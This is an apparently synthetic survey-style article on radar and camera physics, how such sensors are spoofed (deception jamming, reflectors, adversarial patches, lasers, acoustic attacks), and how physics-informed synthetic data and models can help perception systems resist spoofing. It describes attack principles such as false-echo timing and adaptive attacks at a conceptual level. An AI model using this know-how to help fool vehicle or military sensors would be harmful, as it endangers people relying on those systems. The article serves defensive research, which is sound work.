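# Synthetic data and sensor physics in training radar and camera perception to withstand spoofing

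## How radars and cameras measure a scene, and how they can be spoofed

Radars and cameras supply data to the machine-learning models that let cars brake for pedestrians, drones avoid obstacles and military aircraft recognise vehicles on the ground. Spoofing means making such a sensor register something false but plausible, such as an object that is not there. Recordings of real spoofing are scarce, so researchers who want models to withstand it work largely with synthetic data, which a simulator or generative model computes, rather than measured data, which come from a real sensor. Many also use physics-informed learning, which builds known facts about waves and sensors into the training data, the model, the loss function that training minimises, or a check on the model's output. Researchers do not yet know how well such defences would work against a real opponent, and finding out requires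 first understanding what the two sensors measure.

### Distance from a frequency sweep

A radar transmits radio waves and records their echoes. The waves travel at the speed of light, c, about 300 million metres per second, so an echo from an object at range R arrives 2R/c after the signal left. For an object 50 m away, that is a third of a microsecond. Pulsed radars time the delay directly. The usual automotive type, frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar, transmits a long frequency sweep and turns the delay into a frequency, which inexpensive electronics can measure.

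The transmitted frequency climbs steadily over a few tens of microseconds, and engineers call one such sweep a chirp. Iovescu and Rao (2020), in *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors*, use as their example a chirp that starts at 77 GHz and climbs by 4 GHz in 40 microseconds, a slope S of 100 MHz per microsecond. While the echo is on its way, the transmitter keeps climbing. By the time the echo arrives, the outgoing signal is higher in frequency by the slope times the delay. A circuit called a mixer combines the two signals and puts out this difference, the beat frequency:

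f = S × 2R/c = 2RS/c

With the slope above, an object at 7.5 m produces a beat frequency of 5 MHz, and one at 15 m produces 10 MHz. Several objects produce several tones at once, and a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, yields one peak for each distance. According to *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023), automotive receivers filter out beat frequencies above 10 to 20 MHz, partly to save cost. At 100 MHz per microsecond, a limit of 15 MHz means the radar detects nothing beyond 22.5 m, though a gentler slope would extend that range.

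Two objects close together produce two tones close together, and at some point the peaks merge. A Fourier transform over an observation time T can separate tones that differ by at least 1/T. Setting 2SΔR/c equal to 1/T, and using the fact that slope times sweep time is the bandwidth B, gives the range resolution

ΔR = c/2B

Range resolution depends only on bandwidth, not on transmitted power or antenna size. The 4 GHz sweep resolves 3.75 cm. A sweep of 882 MHz resolves 300,000,000 / (2 × 882,000,000) metres, or 0.17 m. Recording set-ups in the research literature have similar resolutions. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) used a bandwidth of 1.5 GHz and range cells of 0.1 m, while the radar used for *CARRADA Dataset* (2020), a public collection of matched camera and radar recordings, resolves 0.20 m.

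### Speed, angle and the point cloud

The radar measures speed from phase, the point a wave has reached in its cycle. If chirps are 60 microseconds apart, an object moving at 10 m/s covers 0.6 mm between them, far too little to change the beat frequency noticeably. But the wavelength at 77 GHz is only 3.9 mm, and the echo's path changes by twice the object's movement. The phase of the beat signal therefore changes by 4πvT/λ from one chirp to the next, where v is the speed, T the time between chirps and λ the wavelength. In this example that is about 110 degrees, which is easy to measure.

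A radar sends a few hundred chirps, together called a frame. A second Fourier transform across the frame sorts the echoes at each distance by how fast their phase changes from chirp to chirp, which depends on the object's speed. A longer frame separates finer differences in speed. The radar in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* sent 512 chirps at intervals of 60 microseconds, a frame of 31 milliseconds, and so distinguished speeds 0.06 m/s apart. This method measures only motion towards or away from the radar, so a car crossing at right angles appears to stand still. A phase change of more than half a cycle between chirps also looks like a smaller change in the opposite direction. With chirps 60 microseconds apart, this happens above roughly 16 m/s, and the radar misreads the speed unless further processing resolves the ambiguity.

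Together the two transforms produce a range-Doppler map, a grid showing how much radar energy returns from each distance and radial speed. Measuring direction requires at least two receiving antennas. An echo from one side reaches the nearer antenna slightly earlier, and the resulting phase difference gives the angle of arrival. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as three successive Fourier transforms, for range, speed and angle. Angle is the weakest of the three measurements. Eight antennas spaced half a wavelength apart resolve about 14 degrees straight ahead, or 12 m at a distance of 50 m, which is wider than three traffic lanes. Combining several transmitters with several receivers improves the resolution, but *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, Guan and colleagues, 2023) still lists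 poor angular resolution among radar's main limitations.

Most cells of a range-Doppler map hold only noise or clutter, meaning unwanted echoes from the ground, walls and vegetation. A fixed threshold would either cause too many false alarms or miss weak objects, so radars commonly adjust the threshold to the surroundings, usually with constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) describes the simplest version, which averages the map over all antennas, squares the magnitudes to get power, and slides a window across the grid. For each cell, the detector averages the neighbouring cells, leaving out the closest ones because a strong echo spills into them, and multiplies the average by a fixed factor to get the threshold. A cell that exceeds its threshold counts as a detection. Strong energy in the neighbouring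 cells raises the threshold and can hide a real object, and Hunt and colleagues point out that an attacker can do this deliberately.

The cells that pass the threshold become a point cloud, a list of points with position, speed and echo strength, which a clustering step groups into objects. The cloud is sparse, and a pedestrian may contribute only a few points. Yao and colleagues describe how information is lost as the digitised signal is turned into a map and then a point cloud. Researchers have trained models on all three. The choice affects which spoofing defences are possible, because a defence that looks for odd phases or misshapen peaks has to work on the data before the threshold removes them.

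An echo's strength depends on the object's radar cross-section, which engineers express as an area although it is not the object's size. It varies with the object's material and shape and the wave's frequency and direction of arrival, and it is one of the harder quantities to simulate accurately.

### Images from a moving radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image by combining echoes collected along the path of a moving platform, usually an aircraft or a satellite. Its resolution in distance depends on bandwidth, as in any radar. Without further processing, the width of the beam would limit its resolution along the flight path. An antenna 1 m long, working at a wavelength of 3 cm, illuminates a strip about 300 m wide at a distance of 10 km, and everything in the strip would blur together. SAR overcomes this limit by treating the successive positions of the antenna as parts of one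 very long antenna. As the platform passes a point on the ground, its distance to that point shrinks and then grows, so the phase of the echo changes in a pattern that depends on where the point lies. For every pixel, a computer takes the echoes from all positions, removes the phase pattern that a reflector at that spot would have produced, and adds them up. Echoes from the spot reinforce each other and the rest largely cancel. In this example, a flight path of 300 m improves the resolution from 300 m to half a metre.

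A vehicle in such an image looks little like it does in a photograph. Much of the energy it returns is concentrated in a few bright dots, which shift and fade as the viewing angle changes. The dots come from scattering centres, which are small parts of the vehicle, such as a corner between two plates, that return a strong echo and can be described by a few physical parameters. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the task of assigning a class, such as a vehicle type, to an object in an image of this kind.

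### From light to a picture

A camera measures incoming light and emits no signal of its own. Its lens focuses the light onto a sensor, where each pixel converts photons into electrons and a circuit turns the accumulated charge into a number. In most colour cameras, a mosaic of filters covers the pixels, so each records only red, green or blue. These unprocessed readings are called RAW data. Until a pixel saturates, its reading is nearly proportional to the light that fell on it, and the noise follows known statistics. For example, a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons fluctuates by about 100, or 1 per cent, while one that collects 100 fluctuates by about 10, or 10 per cent. An image signal processing (ISP) pipeline then turns the readings into a colour image. It fills in the missing colours, balances them, reduces noise and compresses the brightness range. Perception models nearly always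 receive this finished image, and they return a box, a class label and a confidence score for each object they find.

A defender can compare every radar echo with the processor's exact copy of the signal the radar sent, but a camera has no such reference. A single image also does not record distance, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can cover the same pixels. A model therefore has to infer the layout of the scene from appearances it learned in training, and a pattern can exploit those learned appearances without breaking any law of optics.

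### Four routes for a false measurement

Transmitted signals are the oldest route, and the one for which military radar engineers have the most developed vocabulary. Jamming is the transmission of energy that disturbs a radar. Noise jamming raises the background until real echoes disappear in it; deception jamming creates false targets. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, date the modern form of deception to the 1990s, when digital memories became fast enough to record a radar's signal and replay it almost perfectly. They model a false target as a copy of the transmitted signal s(t) with a new amplitude A, delay τ, Doppler shift f_D and phase φ:

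A · s(t − τ) · exp[j(2πf_D·t + φ)]

A spoofer's copy of the radar signal has exactly the same form as a simple real echo. The copy can be weaker than the real target's echo, as long as it exceeds the detection threshold.

The delay determines where the false object appears. Because the radar halves the delay to account for the round trip, an extra delay τ adds cτ/2 to the apparent range, and one microsecond adds 150 m. This kind of spoofing therefore requires precise timing. Hunt and colleagues calculate that an error of 20 nanoseconds misplaces a false object by 3 m. On a short-range automotive radar, a false echo that arrives a full microsecond late would not appear at all, since its beat frequency would fall outside the filter. The false echo's phase must also advance consistently from chirp to chirp, or the second Fourier transform spreads its energy over many speeds. In *Signal Identification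 and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, Graff and Humphreys (2023) add that the spoofer must keep correcting for clock errors and for the relative motion of the two parties, which they call difficult at millimetre wavelengths. They tested their solution in simulation.

Planted objects and reflectors can spoof a radar without a transmitter. Military examples are chaff, a cloud of reflecting material, and passive decoys with the radar signature of the thing they protect. Against cars, researchers have used foil-wrapped objects, cardboard shapes and specially structured reflecting tags. The echo has the right delay and Doppler shift because there is a real object at that spot, and only the interpretation is wrong. The difference from transmitted false targets is greatest in SAR. Calatrava and colleagues call SAR inherently hard to jam because a transmitted false target has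 to match the phase pattern along the whole flight path, although several groups have published ways of doing it. A metal reflector on the ground produces the right pattern automatically. Checks on wave physics alone will therefore not expose it, and a defence has to check whether the object as a whole makes sense. Passive reflectors are less flexible for the opponent, because they cannot adapt once built if the plan changes.

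Printed patterns mainly affect cameras. An adversarial patch is a pattern optimised to make a vision model misread a scene. On a traffic sign or a vehicle, it can make the model miss the object or assign it the wrong class. The camera records the patch correctly and the model makes the error, but researchers treat the two as one system. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against autonomous vehicles, such patches are less reliable on the road than on a screen because the printed pattern is fixed while distance, angle and lighting change as the vehicle approaches. Attackers can design for a range of views in advance, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

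Optical and acoustic attacks interfere with the camera during exposure. Projectors can cast an image onto a road or a sign, and lasers, infrared lamps or other strong lights can distort what the sensor records. Sound can shake the motion sensors in an image stabiliser, which then corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the picture. Zhang and colleagues judge acoustic attacks to be of limited practical use, since they need close range and careful alignment and suffer from background noise. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies, divides the field differently, into patches, three-dimensional objects and "signal spoofers", and puts lasers and sound in the same class as false radio signals. Separating lasers and sound from radio signals is more useful for judging defences, because a test that detects a replayed radio signal may not detect a laser.

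### An opponent is not bad weather

In papers on perception, "adverse conditions" usually means fog, rain, snow or darkness. Yao and colleagues use the word in this sense when they praise radar for working in adverse lighting and weather. "Adverse" is easily confused with "adversarial", but weather does not depend on how a model works. If a detector fails in 1 per cent of foggy scenes, an engineer can estimate that rate from enough recordings and expect it to stay about the same next winter. An opponent who discovers which scenes cause the failures can try to produce them every time. Average accuracy over foggy recordings is therefore weak evidence about spoofing, however many recordings there are.

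Accidental interference lies between the two. *BlueFMCW* (2020) describes a malicious radar that copies its victim's signal, and also two cars of the same model whose identical radars happen to synchronise; either can produce a ghost object. The paper calls both "adversary signals", which is reasonable for designing a receiver because the false tone looks the same. It is less suitable for judging a defence, because accidental synchronisation is rare and brief, whereas a spoofer maintains it. Hunt and colleagues similarly criticise existing methods for removing interference because they assume that it is sporadic and unintended. From here on, "contested environment" means a real setting in which an opponent is actively trying to deceive or disable the sensors.

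### Terms from machine learning

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a model trained on synthetic data meets measured data. Suppose a classifier identifies 95 per cent of vehicles in computed radar images but only 70 per cent in recorded ones. The gap is then 25 percentage points. It arises because every simulator leaves things out, such as echoes that bounce off a wall first or the faults of a particular receiver, and because a neural network will use any regularity that separates the classes, including one that exists only in the simulator. Adding physics narrows the gap, but measurements are still needed. For example, the physical model in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* uses average reflectivities for a car's wheels and body that come from recorded data. It also uses two constants that hold only for the one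 sensor in the study.

Researchers use domain randomisation to narrow the gap between simulated and real data. They vary the simulator's settings widely, such as noise, materials, lighting and sensor position, instead of making it more exact. They hope that real data will then look to the model like one more variation. This can work only for things the simulator has a setting for. If it cannot compute indirect echoes, for example, varying its settings will not prepare a model for them.

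Random variation also rarely hits on the inputs that an opponent would choose. Adversarial training looks for them deliberately, by training a model on attacked inputs with the correct labels. In its standard form it solves a nested problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, f_θ the model with its adjustable parameters θ, and L the loss, which is large when the model is wrong. The inner step finds the most damaging change δ within a permitted set Δ, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce the resulting loss. The choice of Δ matters because training against one set does not guarantee robustness to attacks outside it. Early work on images allowed any change that was small in every pixel, which describes few real attacks. For a radar, a realistic Δ would contain the false echoes that a transmitter could produce, with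 their delays, Doppler shifts and strengths. Defining that set requires the sensor physics described above.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. For example, a check that compares an object's Doppler speed with the rate at which its range changes from frame to frame would catch a crude spoofer who sets the two independently, but not one who knows about the check and makes them agree. Results against attackers who don't know about a defence therefore tend to overstate its effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks remain a serious problem for both robust training and hardware protections.

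A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's parameters, and a black-box attacker has no inside knowledge. Black-box attackers often build an attack against their own model and rely on it also working against the victim's, which is called attack transfer. "Transfer" alone here means that a model or a defence keeps its performance in a new setting. Khan and colleagues use "transferability" in both senses, once for attacks that carry over between models and once for results that carry over to the physical world.

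### From a simulator to a contested environment

A defence that starts in a simulator must pass three steps before anyone can say it works against a real opponent, and passing one step does not imply that it will pass the next.

A model trained on computed signals or images has to perform on recordings from a real sensor. In the cleanest test of this, researchers both simulate and measure the same object from the same angles, so that any difference comes from the simulator and not from the choice of scene. The step from synthetic to measured data need not involve an attacker, so a model can pass it perfectly and still have no resistance to spoofing.

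Many studies simulate the spoofing attack, even when the underlying recording is real. A physical attack has to travel through the air and the antenna or lens, and it arrives with timing errors, misalignment, wrong colours or too little power. These imperfections often weaken the attack, in which case the simulation overstated the threat. Simulation can also understate the threat, because a detector trained on simulated false echoes may learn to recognise a quirk of the simulation and miss physical false echoes that lack it. Khan and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed tested attacks on existing datasets or in simulation, and only a subset tested them physically. They attributed this to cost, safety rules and access to equipment.

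On a test site, the same team usually operates both the sensor and the spoofer, so it knows when the attack will start and what equipment will produce it. An opponent in the field chooses when and how to attack, may combine several methods, and can switch methods after seeing one fail. The target also differs, because a vehicle tracks objects over many frames and compares several sensors. An attack that fools one radar for an instant may therefore have no effect on how the vehicle moves. Zhang and colleagues catalogued 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, of which researchers had tested 4 against a system that combines sensors.

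## Ways of building sensor physics into synthetic data and models

Physics can enter a learning system in four places. It can shape the generator that computes the training data, for example by tracing radio waves through a model of a street. It can restrict augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing recordings to a training set. It can form part of the model or its loss function. It can also provide a check on the output, and *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* does this by comparing a network's estimates of a vehicle's properties with a physical model. The generator needs the closest scrutiny because a model trained on synthetic data learns from it what a genuine echo looks like, and learns the generator's errors too.

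### Following rays through a scene

The most exact way to compute an echo is to solve Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, on a grid that fills the scene. The grid cells must be much smaller than the wavelength. An automotive radar has a wavelength of 3.9 mm, so with cells a tenth that size, a box around one car would hold about 200 billion cells. Most practical simulators therefore treat the wave as a bundle of rays, which works well for objects much larger than the wavelength.

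Bejerano, Tondolo and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Radar*, built a fairly simple simulator of this kind for indoor corridors. It starts from a photograph. One network estimates the distance of every pixel, others divide the picture into objects, and a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, assigns each object a material. It can infer, for instance, that a door in a fire corridor is metal even if the paint hides this. Each material has a known permittivity and conductivity, and these determine how much of a wave its surface reflects. For a wave that strikes a thick slab head-on, the reflected share of the amplitude is

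r = (1 − √ε) / (1 + √ε)

where ε is the complex permittivity relative to air. *Hybrid Physical and Geometrical Optics Method for Modeling Subsurface Imaging* (2026) gives values of 1.99 − 1.12j for a wooden board and 1 − 2,280,000j for a metal target. Squaring the size of r gives the reflected power, which is about 6 per cent for the wood and over 99 per cent for the metal. If the vision-language model mistakes a wooden door for a metal one, the simulated echo is about 17 times too strong.

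The simulator then casts rays from the radar's position, finds where each one meets a surface, reduces its amplitude by the reflection coefficient and follows it for up to two bounces. It sorts the returns by distance and direction and adds them with their phases. The result was much sparser than a real recording, with 251 points per frame against 2,057. Bejerano and colleagues attribute this to scattering from rough surfaces, paths with more bounces and processing inside the sensor, all of which their simulator omits. The photograph's narrow view must also contribute, because the simulated scene effectively covered only about 31 degrees, while the real radar covered 120. If the real points were spread evenly over the angle, about 530 would lie in that 31-degree sector, and the simulator would still have produced fewer than half that number.

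A more complete method combines shooting and bouncing rays with physical optics. The simulator shoots a dense grid of rays and follows them from surface to surface as if each surface were a mirror. It then uses physical optics, which treats each illuminated patch as locally flat, to estimate the electric current that the wave drives in the patch, and adds up the radiation from these currents at the receiver. A simulated metal plate therefore scatters energy over a narrow range of angles, as a real plate does, rather than in a single direction. The results for sharp edges and shadowed areas remain approximate.

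In *A Physics-Informed Digital Twin Framework*, Trinh, Ratto and colleagues (2026) applied this method to people walking in a corridor. They used measured electrical properties for the walls, floor and ceiling, and animated the bodies with motion-capture data. Their simulator followed the rays until the remaining power fell below a threshold, so it included much more multipath (echoes that reach the receiver via other surfaces). The simulated background still had far less noise than the real one, and the team had to correct it with a ten-second recording of the empty corridor. This correction is a form of calibrated domain randomisation.

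Once the paths are known, computing the radar signal is straightforward. A path with amplitude a_k and round-trip delay τ_k adds one tone to the beat signal. Apart from a very small correction, the sum is

x(t) = Σ a_k · exp[j2π(f₀τ_k + Sτ_k·t)]

where f₀ is the frequency at which the sweep starts and S its slope. The term Sτ_k is the beat frequency, which gives the distance, and f₀τ_k sets the phase. The simulator in *RadarTwin* (2026) writes this signal in the raw data format of a commercial Texas Instruments radar. The same Fourier transforms and detection threshold then process both simulated and recorded data, so a difference between the two cannot come from the processing.

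Phase is easy to simulate incorrectly. *Scalable RF Simulation in Generative 4D Worlds* (2025) points out that many simulators cast rays at random, so the rays hit slightly different points on a surface in each frame. At 77 GHz, a 1 mm change in path length shifts the phase by about 90 degrees, so random rays can make a stationary wall appear to move. The paper's simulator avoids this by tracing one common set of paths from the centre of all the radar positions. Irregular phase is one of the clues that could expose a false echo, but if the simulator adds the same irregularity to genuine echoes, a model trained on them cannot learn that clue.

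Ray tracing needs a three-dimensional scene, a material for every surface and the radar's design data. The amount of computation depends on how much of the wave physics the simulator includes. For the metal target behind a wooden board, the calculation covered 256 frequencies at each of about 250 antenna positions, or some 64,000 combinations for a single image. Receiver faults, such as leakage from the transmitter or a frequency sweep that is not perfectly linear, appear in the simulated data only if the developer measures and adds them.

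### A measured response in place of the electronics

Radar manufacturers often keep their antenna layouts and processing algorithms secret, which makes it difficult to fully simulate a commercial sensor. *RadSimReal* (Bialer and Haitman, 2024), a General Motors project, gets around this by using the radar's point spread function, which captures the combined effect of the hardware and the processing. This function is the shape that a single small reflector produces in the radar's output, a blob covering several cells that is narrow in distance and speed and wide in angle. An engineer can record it by pointing the radar at a pole or a metal corner reflector, without knowing anything about the radar's design.

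The first half of the simulation is conventional. The driving simulator CARLA supplies a street scene, and ray tracing turns it into a dense set of reflection points, whose strengths depend on material, orientation and distance. Bialer and Haitman then skip the received signal and all its processing. They place a copy of the point spread function h at every reflection point, scale it by the strength a_k, and add noise n:

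I(r, θ, v) = Σ a_k · h(r − r_k, θ − θ_k, v − v_k) + n

Here r, θ and v are distance, angle and speed. Bialer and Haitman say that using the whole point spread function gives a result identical to that of a conventional simulation. In practice they keep only the central part, which holds 99 per cent of the energy. The rest lies about 80 decibels below the peak, far below the noise. Dropping it shrinks the function by a factor of more than 1,000 and reduces the computation in this step by about the same factor.

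The method requires measuring the response and the noise level once for each type of radar. It captures hardware effects that change the shape of the blob, but it misses anything the ray tracer leaves out, which may include multipath. It also assumes that the radar responds linearly, so it does not model a receiver overloaded by a strong signal.

The main drawback for work on spoofing is that every object gets the same well-formed blob. A researcher could create a ghost car by adding reflection points, but it would represent a spoofer with perfect timing. A real spoofer whose clock drifts would produce a smeared peak, which these training images would not include.

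### Fields learned from radar and camera recordings

A neural field is a network that stores a scene as a function: given a point in space and a viewing direction, it returns physical properties such as reflectivity. Nobody has to draw the scene or look up its materials, because training adjusts the field until it reproduces actual recordings. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RadarSim*, trained such fields on radar and camera data together. For a point i at distance r_i, they compute the strength of the return as

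C_i = (g / r_i²) · c_i · α_i · Π(1 − α_j)²

where g is the antenna gain, c_i the reflectivity towards the radar and α_i the density of the material at that point. The product runs over all nearer points on the same line and gives the share of the signal that they let through. It is squared because the signal passes them twice, once on the way out and once on the way back.

The radar moves and the scene stands still, so a point's radial speed depends only on its direction relative to the motion. All points with the same distance and radial speed lie on a circle, and the sum of the echoes from that circle gives one cell of the range-Doppler map. It is difficult to tell from radar alone where on the circle an echo came from. The camera resolves angles much more finely, so the team first trains a field on the images and then uses its geometry as the starting point for the radar field. The two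 fields can then diverge with further training, because radio waves pass through cardboard, foam and cloth. In one test scene, the radar field contained a person sitting inside a closed tent, while the camera field contained only the tent.

Each scene required a recording of three to five minutes and about two hours of training on one graphics processor. The team tested the fields on the last fifth of each recording. The structural similarity between computed and recorded maps, which is 1 for identical images, averaged 0.82. The best earlier method, which used radar alone, reached 0.80. The comparison excluded cells below a noise threshold, so it gives no evidence that the noise is realistic. The advantage was smaller indoors, where multipath is common. In a garden with metal edging and bushes, the earlier method did slightly better on one of two measures.

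A field of this kind can compute what the radar would have recorded from a new position or with antennas it does not have. It covers only the place where the recording was made, and the version in *RadarSim* has no moving objects. The equation for the return also contains no phase. The field could provide a realistic background for a spoofing experiment, but not the phase errors that distinguish one spoofer from another.

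### Radar points generated from pictures

Diffusion models rely less on physics and more on data. Guided by an input such as text or an image, they start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible sample remains. In *RadarGen*, Fidler, Ding and colleagues (2025) used one to generate automotive radar points from a vehicle's camera images. Existing networks first estimate the distance, type and motion of everything in the images. The program projects these estimates onto an overhead map and keeps only the motion towards or away from the vehicle, since this is what a radar measures. The diffusion model then generates three more maps, which show the density of radar points, their radar cross-section and their Doppler speed. During training, the team blurred the density maps with a known function, so a final calculation can undo the blur and recover individual points.

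Training took two days on eight graphics processors and used 431 clips from a public collection of truck recordings. The model needs no data on materials or radar design. It can reflect multipath and noise only as far as they affected the recorded points, and no setting controls them separately. Fidler and colleagues say they did not model radar mechanisms explicitly, because that would require raw data and design details that are often unavailable. They also warn that the model can generate false points in areas the cameras do not cover.

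In one demonstration of the method, editing a car into a truck changed the radar points to match and removed points from the area that the truck now hid. A researcher could pair the new points with the unedited images to create a truck that only the radar detects. However, these points would resemble a real truck's echo, with no trace of a spoofer's transmitter. Point clouds also no longer contain the signal's phase or the shape of its peaks. The diffusion model in *MIMORPHEUS* (2026) works at an earlier processing stage, generating the echoes of a multi-antenna radar, but it is intended for estimating human poses.

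### Signatures that no moving body could produce

When training images are scarce, developers of image recognition systems flip, rotate and stretch the ones they have. A flipped photograph of a cat still looks like a real cat, but the same changes to radar data can produce a signal that no real object would create. Research on human motion shows this most clearly. A walking person's torso, arms and legs move at different speeds, and each adds its own Doppler shift. Engineers call this pattern the micro-Doppler signature and display it as a spectrogram, with time on one axis and frequency on the other.

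The Doppler frequency is 2v/λ, where v is the radial velocity. Reversing a walker's motion in time reverses every velocity, so a correct flip of a spectrogram along the time axis would also have to change the sign of all the frequencies. Flipping time alone yields a body that moves forwards while its limbs go through their cycle in reverse. Stretching the frequency axis by 20 per cent makes every part of the body move 20 per cent faster. If the steps keep their duration, each must become 20 per cent longer, which requires a taller person. Rotating the spectrogram is worse because it mixes time with frequency.

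*Physics-informed Data Augmentation for Human Radar Signatures* (Focante, 2023) tested such changes on a classifier that had to tell whether a walking person carried a rifle. Imperfect physics did less harm than the argument suggests. Stretching the signatures, or moving part of the recording from the end to the beginning, raised accuracy by up to 13 per cent when only a tenth of the training subjects were available. Neither change is strictly correct, but both preserved the arm movement that separates the two classes. Tolerating such physical errors could be dangerous in a spoofing detector, where physical consistency may be what separates real signals from spoofed ones.

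Generative adversarial networks (GANs) can produce impossible signatures as well. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into samples, and a discriminator, which tries to tell these from real ones. Training pits the two against each other until the samples look convincing. Erol, Gurbuz and Amin (2020), in *Motion Classification using Kinematically Sifted ACGAN-Synthesized Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, trained one on 1,586 recordings of eight activities and generated 5,000 signatures of each. They then applied three rules to the walking signatures:

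- The pattern must repeat, because walking does.
- The torso must be slower than the legs.
- A person who moves towards the radar must not produce strong frequencies of the opposite sign.

Fifteen per cent of the generated walking signatures broke all three rules. Only the rules on the torso and on direction apply to falls, and 10 per cent of the generated falls failed. Erol and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove impossible samples from the generator's output before training a classifier, which improved its accuracy on measured signatures by 9 per cent. They note that a signature can pass the rules and still represent an impossible movement. Such samples would harm a detector of false echoes more than an activity classifier, because the detector would learn that genuine echoes sometimes break the laws of motion.

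A physics-aware GAN discourages bad samples during training instead of discarding them afterwards. *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Dynamic, Data-Driven Radar Target Recognition* (Gurbuz, 2024) describes a GAN with several branches and an extra loss term for physical agreement. Its samples improved classification by 9 per cent over real data alone, and by 6 per cent over samples from a strong conventional GAN.

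Another approach uses a generator to add realistic detail to the output of a physical simulation. In *Synthesis of Through-Wall Micro-Doppler Signatures of Human Motions Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Yasmeen and Ram (2024) used a GAN to turn simulated free-space signatures into ones distorted by a wall's attenuation and multipath. They trained the GAN on electromagnetic simulations, so it can't model multipath more accurately than those simulations do.

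Generative models also do not always preserve the physics of their input. Focante gave several GANs simulated walkers with a known speed and step cycle, then measured both in the output. Depending on the design, speed changed by about 8 per cent on average and cycle duration by 7 to 10 per cent, although part of this was measurement error. In a GAN with one branch for the simulation and another for random noise, the noise branch produced most of the limb movements, while the simulation branch mainly supplied the background.

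### Physics inside the model and the loss

A loss function can reward physical agreement directly. *A Novel Micro-Doppler Coherence Loss for Deep Learning Radar Applications* (2024) starts from a network that learns to reproduce spectrograms. The usual loss is the mean squared error over all pixels, in which a faint but informative arm movement counts for little. The paper adds a term for the micro-Doppler components:

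J = L_MSE + 4 · L_μD

The weight of 4 determines how strongly the added term influences training. Such a term encourages a network to follow the rule, but the network can still break it on inputs unlike those in training.

Building the physics into the model is stricter. In *RadarSim*, for example, every prediction the neural field makes has to pass through the equation for the radar return. *SPIRIT* (2026) applies the same idea to SAR imaging. Its model contains a differentiable renderer, a simulator that can also calculate how a small change in the scene would change the signal. The program starts with a guess of the scene, computes the expected signal, compares it with the measurement and corrects the guess.

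The model cannot account for effects its equations leave out. The renderer in *SPIRIT* ignores most echoes that bounce more than once, and so does the separate simulator that produced its synthetic test data. The test data therefore partly share the model's assumptions, as the paper acknowledges. A good score shows that the reconstruction works on that data, but is weak evidence that it would work in a room or street with heavy multipath.

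### Measuring whether synthetic data are realistic

The simplest test of synthetic radar data is to compare it with real data by eye. Bialer and Haitman simulated a street from laser-scanner measurements taken alongside a real radar recording, and the simulated radar image closely resembled the real one. They also made a statistical comparison using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images lie in the features of an image-recognition network; lower values mean greater similarity. Their synthetic images scored 6.54 against a set of real training images, while real test images from the same collection scored 6.76. The synthetic data was thus slightly closer to the training set than other real data was, which is encouraging but also suggests that the measure misses some differences. Erol and colleagues had already cautioned that such measures, designed for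 optical images, are not necessarily valid for radar.

A detector trained on real data can provide a harder test. When Fidler and colleagues ran one on the points from *RadarGen*, its detection score was 0.30, compared with 0.48 on real points, even though the generated points landed inside 66 per cent of the marked objects. The detector evidently relied on details that the generator had not reproduced.

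Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?*, designed two measures of whether data obey a particular law, which neither of the previous tests checks. They studied networks that predict a radar spectrogram from motion capture, in which cameras track reflective markers on a person's body. One man wearing 53 markers walked in front of a 5.8 GHz radar. The networks trained mainly on straight diagonal walks, then predicted the spectrogram for a recording in which he walked freely.

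Frequency-velocity alignment (FVA) measures how closely the predicted Doppler frequency follows the body's motion. The markers give the radial speed v of each body part, which the formula 2v/λ converts to a frequency. The average of these frequencies, with larger body parts weighted more heavily, gives a reference curve. FVA is the correlation between this curve and the average frequency in the predicted spectrogram, so 1 means perfect correlation and 0 means none.

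The Doppler consistency score (DCS) tests what happens when the speed changes. The researchers multiply all marker speeds by a factor α_k, using ten values from 0.1 to 1, and measure the factor α̂_k by which the predicted frequencies change. Since frequency is proportional to speed, the two should be equal:

DCS = 1 − Σ(α_k − α̂_k)² / Σ(α_k − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average of the ten factors. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A variant reverses the direction of motion and counts how often the predicted frequency changes sign, as it should; guessing would score 0.5. The table gives averages over six training runs. "Attention" is the mechanism by which a network of the transformer type combines information from different markers or moments.

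| Network | Mean error (dB) | FVA | DCS | Sign reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, all markers together | 4.76 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Transformer, markers grouped by body part | 4.82 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Grouped, no attention across markers | 4.73 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Grouped, no attention across time | 4.95 | 0.30 | −1.12 | 0.05 |
| Grouped, no attention at all | 5.00 | 0.28 | −0.09 | 0.06 |
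| Simple network with one hidden layer | 8.03 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

Removing attention across time raised the mean error by less than 0.3 decibels, or about 6 per cent, which a developer tracking only that measure would hardly notice. But FVA fell from above 0.9 to about 0.3, and the predicted frequencies no longer scaled with speed. When the motion reversed, the networks without this attention kept the original sign almost every time, probably because they average over the moments in a window and lose their order. Even the best networks got the sign right only 70 per cent of the time.

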